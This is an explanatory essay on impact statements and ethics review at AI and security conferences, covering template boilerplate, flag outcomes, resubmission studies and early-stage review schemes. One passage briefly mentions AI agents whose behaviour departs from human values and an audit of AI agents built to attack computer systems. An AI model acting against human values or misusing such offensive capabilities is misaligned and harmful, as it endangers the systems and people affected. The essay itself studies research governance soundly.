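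New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires a statement, and Barnett and colleagues found one in 49 of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms. Most were a paragraph that followed the wording of the conference's guidelines, and few went beyond funding and the recruitment of participants. Barnett and colleagues treat this as shallow compliance. But NIME asks about funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, along with anything else that helps "ethically situate" the research, and its guidelines do not mention consequences for society. Authors largely answered what NIME asked, so the result reflects the question as much as the fact that statements were compulsory.

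The third group consisted of 25 prominent papers on generating music, 13 of which had an ethics statement. Barnett and colleagues single out the 1,576-word statement by Thickstun and colleagues as effective. In it, Thickstun's team accepts that generative models of music can plagiarise, and explains that a model trained mostly on Western music will tend to complete a piece according to Western rules of composition.

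Their main example of a poor statement comes from the paper on Moûsai, a music generator whose developers collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify. The developers disclosed this, but used the statement to argue that copyright law allowed it and did not discuss how it might affect musicians. Other authors mentioned that their data was biased without explaining how.

Only two of 13 statements in the prominent papers mention copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 substantial ones at ISMIR. Twenty of the 25 prominent papers had at least one author from industry, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies do not want to admit the possibility in print. Prunkl and colleagues predicted this sort of pressure in 2021. The numbers are small, and deciding which statements are effective is partly a matter of judgement. One of the three statements that Barnett and colleagues recommend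 as models comes from a paper by two members of their own team.

### Safety, misuse and large-scale harm

When authors mention safety, they seem mostly to mean that a system works reliably and does not hurt anyone when used as intended. Ashurst and colleagues list safety beside robustness among the common topics of 2020, and "medical" and "robots" were among the most frequent words for areas of application. Nanayakkara and colleagues found advice on safe and effective use in 20.7% of their sample. People who worry about AI systems escaping human control or helping someone cause mass casualties use "safety" in a much broader sense.

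"Safety" occurred 202 times in the 1,898 statements and "malicious" 113 times, so at most 11% of statements used the word "safety" and at most 6% used "malicious". "Privacy" was more common, with 403 occurrences. These counts are only a rough guide because authors can describe misuse in other terms.

Liu and colleagues, who read the 2021 statements for meaning, found that 14% mentioned hostile or malicious users. Authors repeatedly cited deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. One team wrote that its work could help someone develop biochemical weapons, and another discussed AI agents whose behaviour departs from human values. Liu and colleagues remark that the dangers cited differ widely in severity, but neither they nor Ashurst and colleagues counted large-scale harm as a separate category. The EMNLP figures do not isolate it either, because the conference's question covers everything from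 bias to dual use.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems for security testing, a field where misuse is an obvious risk. The audit covered whole papers, not only ethics sections. Of the 54 papers, 57% acknowledged that the work was dual use, and 15% reported a concrete measure to reduce the danger to others. The share that named the risk is far higher than in Liu and colleagues' general sample, but more than four in ten papers still did not mention it. In both samples, authors named risks much more often than they reported measures to reduce them.

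### Counting the template sentence

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML authors use the template sentence, although the papers needed for one exist. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports over 2,600 main-track papers for the first year of the rule, and ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025) reports 3,260 for the second.

A researcher could download these papers and search the text under the heading "Impact Statement" for the template sentence. The search would have to accept both "none which we feel" and the corrected "none of which we feel", since some authors in 2026 will have used an old template file. It should also ignore line breaks and small edits, and leave out position papers, whose statements are optional.

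The researcher would then need to sort the matches, because some authors only copy the text while others add a paragraph about their own work. A simple search would also pick up papers like *Tool-Genesis*, which contains the sentence only because ICML's instructions were never deleted. It would miss statements that say the same thing in other words, so the count would understate the amount of boilerplate. Reading a few hundred statements by hand would show how large these errors are. For 2026, the researcher could also compare each accepted paper with its original submission to see who replaced the sentence during review, much as *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) traces the effects of ethics flags across resubmissions.

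The resulting percentage would be easy to misread. ICML meant the template sentence for low-risk papers, so it should be common at a conference with many such papers. For example, two conferences could each have 100 papers, of which 60 use the template sentence and 10 carry a specific risk.

| Invented example | Conference A | Conference B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that use the template sentence | 60 | 60 |
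| Papers with a specific risk | 10 | 10 |
| Papers with a specific risk that use the template sentence | 1 | 9 |

At conference A, nine of the ten teams with something to disclose wrote their own statement, and the exemption mostly spared people pointless work. At conference B, nine of the ten used the template instead of disclosing it, while 39 of the 40 original statements came from teams whose papers carried no specific risk. Both conferences have the same 60% rate of template use, so that figure alone doesn't show the difference between them.

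Telling them apart requires deciding which papers carry a specific risk. Readers could judge this from the paper with its impact statement removed, so that the statement does not sway them. Two people should rate each paper to show how far they agree. If only one paper in ten carries such a risk, a random sample of 300 would yield about 30, so it would make sense to add papers from fields such as voice cloning and face recognition and report those separately. The same readers could then check whether the teams that wrote their own statements had named the risk, since an original paragraph about something harmless would be no more useful than the template.

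## Whether statements and ethics review change the research

Researchers can identify the right risk in an impact statement without changing their research. Statements and ethics review may lead authors to revise a paper's text, program chairs to change their decision about publishing it, or researchers to change the work itself. A new warning can help readers who build on the paper, and a rejection can deter other teams, but only a change to the research question, data, methods or release plan makes the project itself safer.

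A statement written at submission comes too late for most such changes. The voice-cloning team can still keep the model private or test whether existing detectors catch the output, but it cannot undo having recorded people without their consent. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025) describes a real case in which researchers experimented on the Linux kernel, which is widely used open-source software, without its developers' consent. During peer review, the researchers were advised to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. A leading conference accepted the paper and the researchers later withdrew it, but the experiment was already over.

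Few authors seem to think about harm early, although they know the requirement is coming. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers with experience in company laboratories, and 16 said they start considering the statement only close to the deadline.

### Publication decisions

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest published account of how ethics review affects decisions. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%. The program chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors fix ethical problems, and eventually accepted all eight in full. They rejected another because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. Ethics review therefore visibly changed the decision on about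 one submission in a thousand. A separate track for datasets rejected one more paper, partly on ethical grounds.

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% overall. This doesn't show that flags hurt a paper's chances, because some reviewers flagged papers for poorly presented results.

Flags were also inconsistent. NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees that year. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random. When two ethics reviewers assessed a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases.

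Many ethics reviewers asked for a fuller discussion of the problem, although some wanted another experiment, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the data or code. Authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews. The reviewers found the checklist's pointers to the relevant passages inadequate and often had to read the whole paper. Bengio and colleagues thought a designated section on negative impact would make reviewing easier, which is a practical argument for ICML's statement even if authors learn nothing from writing it.

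Reports from other conferences and years are similar but less detailed. In 2021, the North American computational linguistics conference (NAACL) accepted seven papers conditionally. Its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* says most of the conditions included clarifying how the studies had handled research on people. In 2022, NeurIPS confirmed ethical issues in 31 of 81 flagged dataset papers, and the ethics chairs considered four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flagged papers the following year, but not what happened to them.

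ICML appears to have published no figures on flags, conditional acceptances or rejections on ethical grounds since its impact statement rule began in 2024, though it has published figures on other matters. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on using language models.

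### What authors change after an ethics flag

ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, including rejected papers, so outsiders can check what authors do after a rejection, when the original reviewers no longer have power over them. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and two colleagues collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

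The team searched a scholarly database for later versions of those papers, using titles, surnames and distinctive terms from the abstracts. They read 601 likely matches and confirmed 446 as resubmissions of the same project. For each, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
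| None visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as limitations or discussion of harm | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |

Authors changed methods or procedures in 76 cases, or 17%. Some removed identifying information, some introduced consent or ethics board review, and others added safety evaluations or restricted access to data.

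To find out why authors changed so little, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different kinds of outcome. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and in at least one case that reviewer gave the paper a higher score than the others did, so authors preparing a resubmission had good reason to concentrate on the technical complaints. In six of the 25 cases, the researchers were already following the practice in question before their paper was flagged, so rewording the paper to describe what they had done was the right response.

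The team invited 25 authors to an interview and three accepted. One thought peer review was "mostly to filter out papers". Another compared it to a coin flip and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. The third regarded the main criticism as a matter of presentation, yet had recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Three volunteers cannot represent the field, and the third case shows that authors may distinguish editing from research differently than the team did.

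### How much the 17% can show

The study covers flags at ICLR, not ICML or the writing of impact statements. A reviewer's specific objection might push authors harder than a general requirement to write a statement, in which case statements would probably change research even less than flags do. But authors may also resist a stranger's criticism and act on a worry of their own. The study doesn't show which is true. It also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have made changes before publication.

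The larger gap is the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers that the team did not trace to a resubmission. Some authors may have abandoned their projects because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect. The overall share of projects changed or dropped could be anywhere from 4% (76 of 1,857), if none of the untraced projects were, to 80% (1,487 of 1,857), if all of them were.

Neither extreme is likely. The search will have missed some papers that were resubmitted under a new title with different co-authors. Also, 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers came from 2026, and many of their authors had had little time to resubmit when the study appeared that September. The true share could still be far from 17% in either direction. Even with an exact figure, it would be unclear how many authors acted because of the flag, since researchers also drop projects because of weak results or a lack of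 money.

There is also no comparison with papers that nobody flagged, and authors often add evaluations between submissions anyway. If, say, 10% of similar unflagged papers gained the same kinds of safeguard, flags would account for only about seven of the 17 percentage points. The inconsistency at NeurIPS suggests that reviewers miss many papers others would flag, so researchers could make this comparison by matching flagged ICLR papers with unflagged ones that raise the same problem.

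Mistaken flags, by contrast, may make the rate of substantive changes look too low. If 35% of the 446 papers had no real ethical issue, as at NeurIPS in 2021, about 290 had something to fix. Even if all 76 substantive changes were to those papers, only 26% of them changed. So mistaken flags could explain part of the low rate, but probably not most of it.

### Making a flag last

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag and explain whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern, without telling the other reviewers which conference raised it or what scores the paper received. This would prevent authors from making a concession in one review and quietly dropping it before the next.

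This would take authors a few minutes and require conferences to do some extra ethics reviews. The greater burden would be on authors whose first flag was a mistake, who would have to answer it again at every conference. Enforcement would also be uneven, because ICML and NeurIPS publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, so outsiders could not check whether an author had hidden a flag raised at either conference. No conference seems to have tried the idea. The evidence for it is the pattern of abandoned concessions, which shows a problem but not that disclosure would solve it.

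### Reviewing the plan instead of the paper

The same team suggests that conferences review the ethics of a project early, before they consider a full paper, so that researchers can still change how they collect data or design experiments. The number of submissions makes this difficult. ICML's 497 rejections imply roughly 25,000 submissions in 2026. NeurIPS ethics reviewers handled four or five papers each in 2021. At that rate, ICML would need at least 5,000 reviewers to give each paper one early review.

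A voluntary ethics advice service would take less effort than a requirement, but would miss the people who most need it. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, interviewed 20 members of the computer security community, including former program chairs. Two senior interviewees recalled a service that gave authors early advice on ethics. The organisers closed it because few people used it, and because researchers who wrote problematic papers often had not considered ethics beforehand.

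Since 2020, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI has given researchers a stronger incentive by requiring them to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive its grant money. They describe the risks to society and commit to ways of reducing them. At least two academics from different fields comment, and the review panel can ask for changes before it makes a recommendation to the funder.

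*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the panel's first year, when it reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. That count is a useful measure of what researchers miss when they write alone, as most do with impact statements.

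Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said that the process had influenced their design. But only four of 16 interviewees named a concrete change, including one whose team was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected some influence, and five saw none. The last thought the review could have mattered, but had already collected the data that worried the panel, even though the review took place at the funding stage.

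Some interviewees credited the statement itself. An engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassing itself in front of the panel. Supporters of impact statements want this kind of reflection, but the team did it because experts would read the result and could hold up the grant. ICML authors who use the template sentence can expect much less scrutiny.

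Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what researchers thought beforehand and had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review. Some commitments were only about what researchers would write. For example, a team building a workplace stress sensor satisfied the panel by promising, after a discussion, to explain the sensor's privacy features in all its papers.

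The programme has lasted, however. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants, reported that the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. In one, researchers planning software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. They then consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel, which began work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

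Ethics review takes up qualified panellists' time and delays funding. Stanford HAI suggests that public funders could save effort by adding one or two qualified reviewers to their existing panels. The review would not cover a company that pays for its own research.

### An impact assessment for company researchers

Deng and colleagues designed a tool for those researchers. They developed it with the 25 people they had interviewed, who had worked at 12 companies, and with 16 experts on impact assessment. The seventh version has 16 questions on the project, its intended uses, its possible effects and plans to reduce harm. It asks separately about accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and harm from intended use. Researchers can return to it as the work develops.

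Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried it for a week on their current projects. They spent between 25 and 150 minutes on it, with an average of 81. Fourteen thought it could help them draft an impact statement, and 12 said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should consider negative impact. One intern, who was working on technology for blind people, had assumed the technology could do no harm but found unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

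Eight of the 15 would not commit to using it again, and many found it too long. An intern working on reinforcement learning theory thought most of the questions about impact did not apply. The trial had no comparison group and did not follow the projects afterwards, and Deng and colleagues did not analyse the answers because the work was unpublished. The trial therefore provides evidence that some people find the questions useful, but its only evidence of changed research is a stated intention.

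Interviewees also described obstacles that no questionnaire can remove. A junior researcher working on face-swapping had thought about misuse by teenagers but kept quiet to avoid dampening a manager's enthusiasm. Others lost control of their research once product teams took it over. One expert reported that assessments at their organisation improved drastically after researchers learned that managers would read them. Many NeurIPS authors had asked for examples, but two other experts warned that a library of completed assessments might encourage copying.

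### Compulsory ethics sections in computer security

Security conferences are a closer parallel to ICML. In 2025, USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, made an ethics section compulsory for all papers and allowed an extra page for it. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because authors had left the section out. A program chair said that almost everyone they had spoken to hated the rule.

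More than half of the 20 interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect. One had thought about ethics more than for any other conference and now used that work as a starting point for later papers. Two junior researchers, however, described copying from other papers or having a language model write the section. People interested in ethics were probably more willing to be interviewed, so the proportion who reflect may be lower among authors in general. Much of security ethics also concerns how researchers treat live systems and report flaws, and they can change those practices more easily than the long-term effects of a new algorithm.

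Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section compulsory with clearly defined exceptions. Authors could certify that they had nothing to discuss only after considering four questions from the USENIX guidelines: who has a stake in the work, how it might affect them, what could reduce the harm, and whether the project should go ahead. ICML could require the same of authors who want to use the template sentence. This would add a few minutes for a convergence proof, and the voice-cloning team would at least have to name the people its work might harm. Nobody has yet tested whether answering the questions leads authors to change their research, and the last question would be most useful before the project begins.
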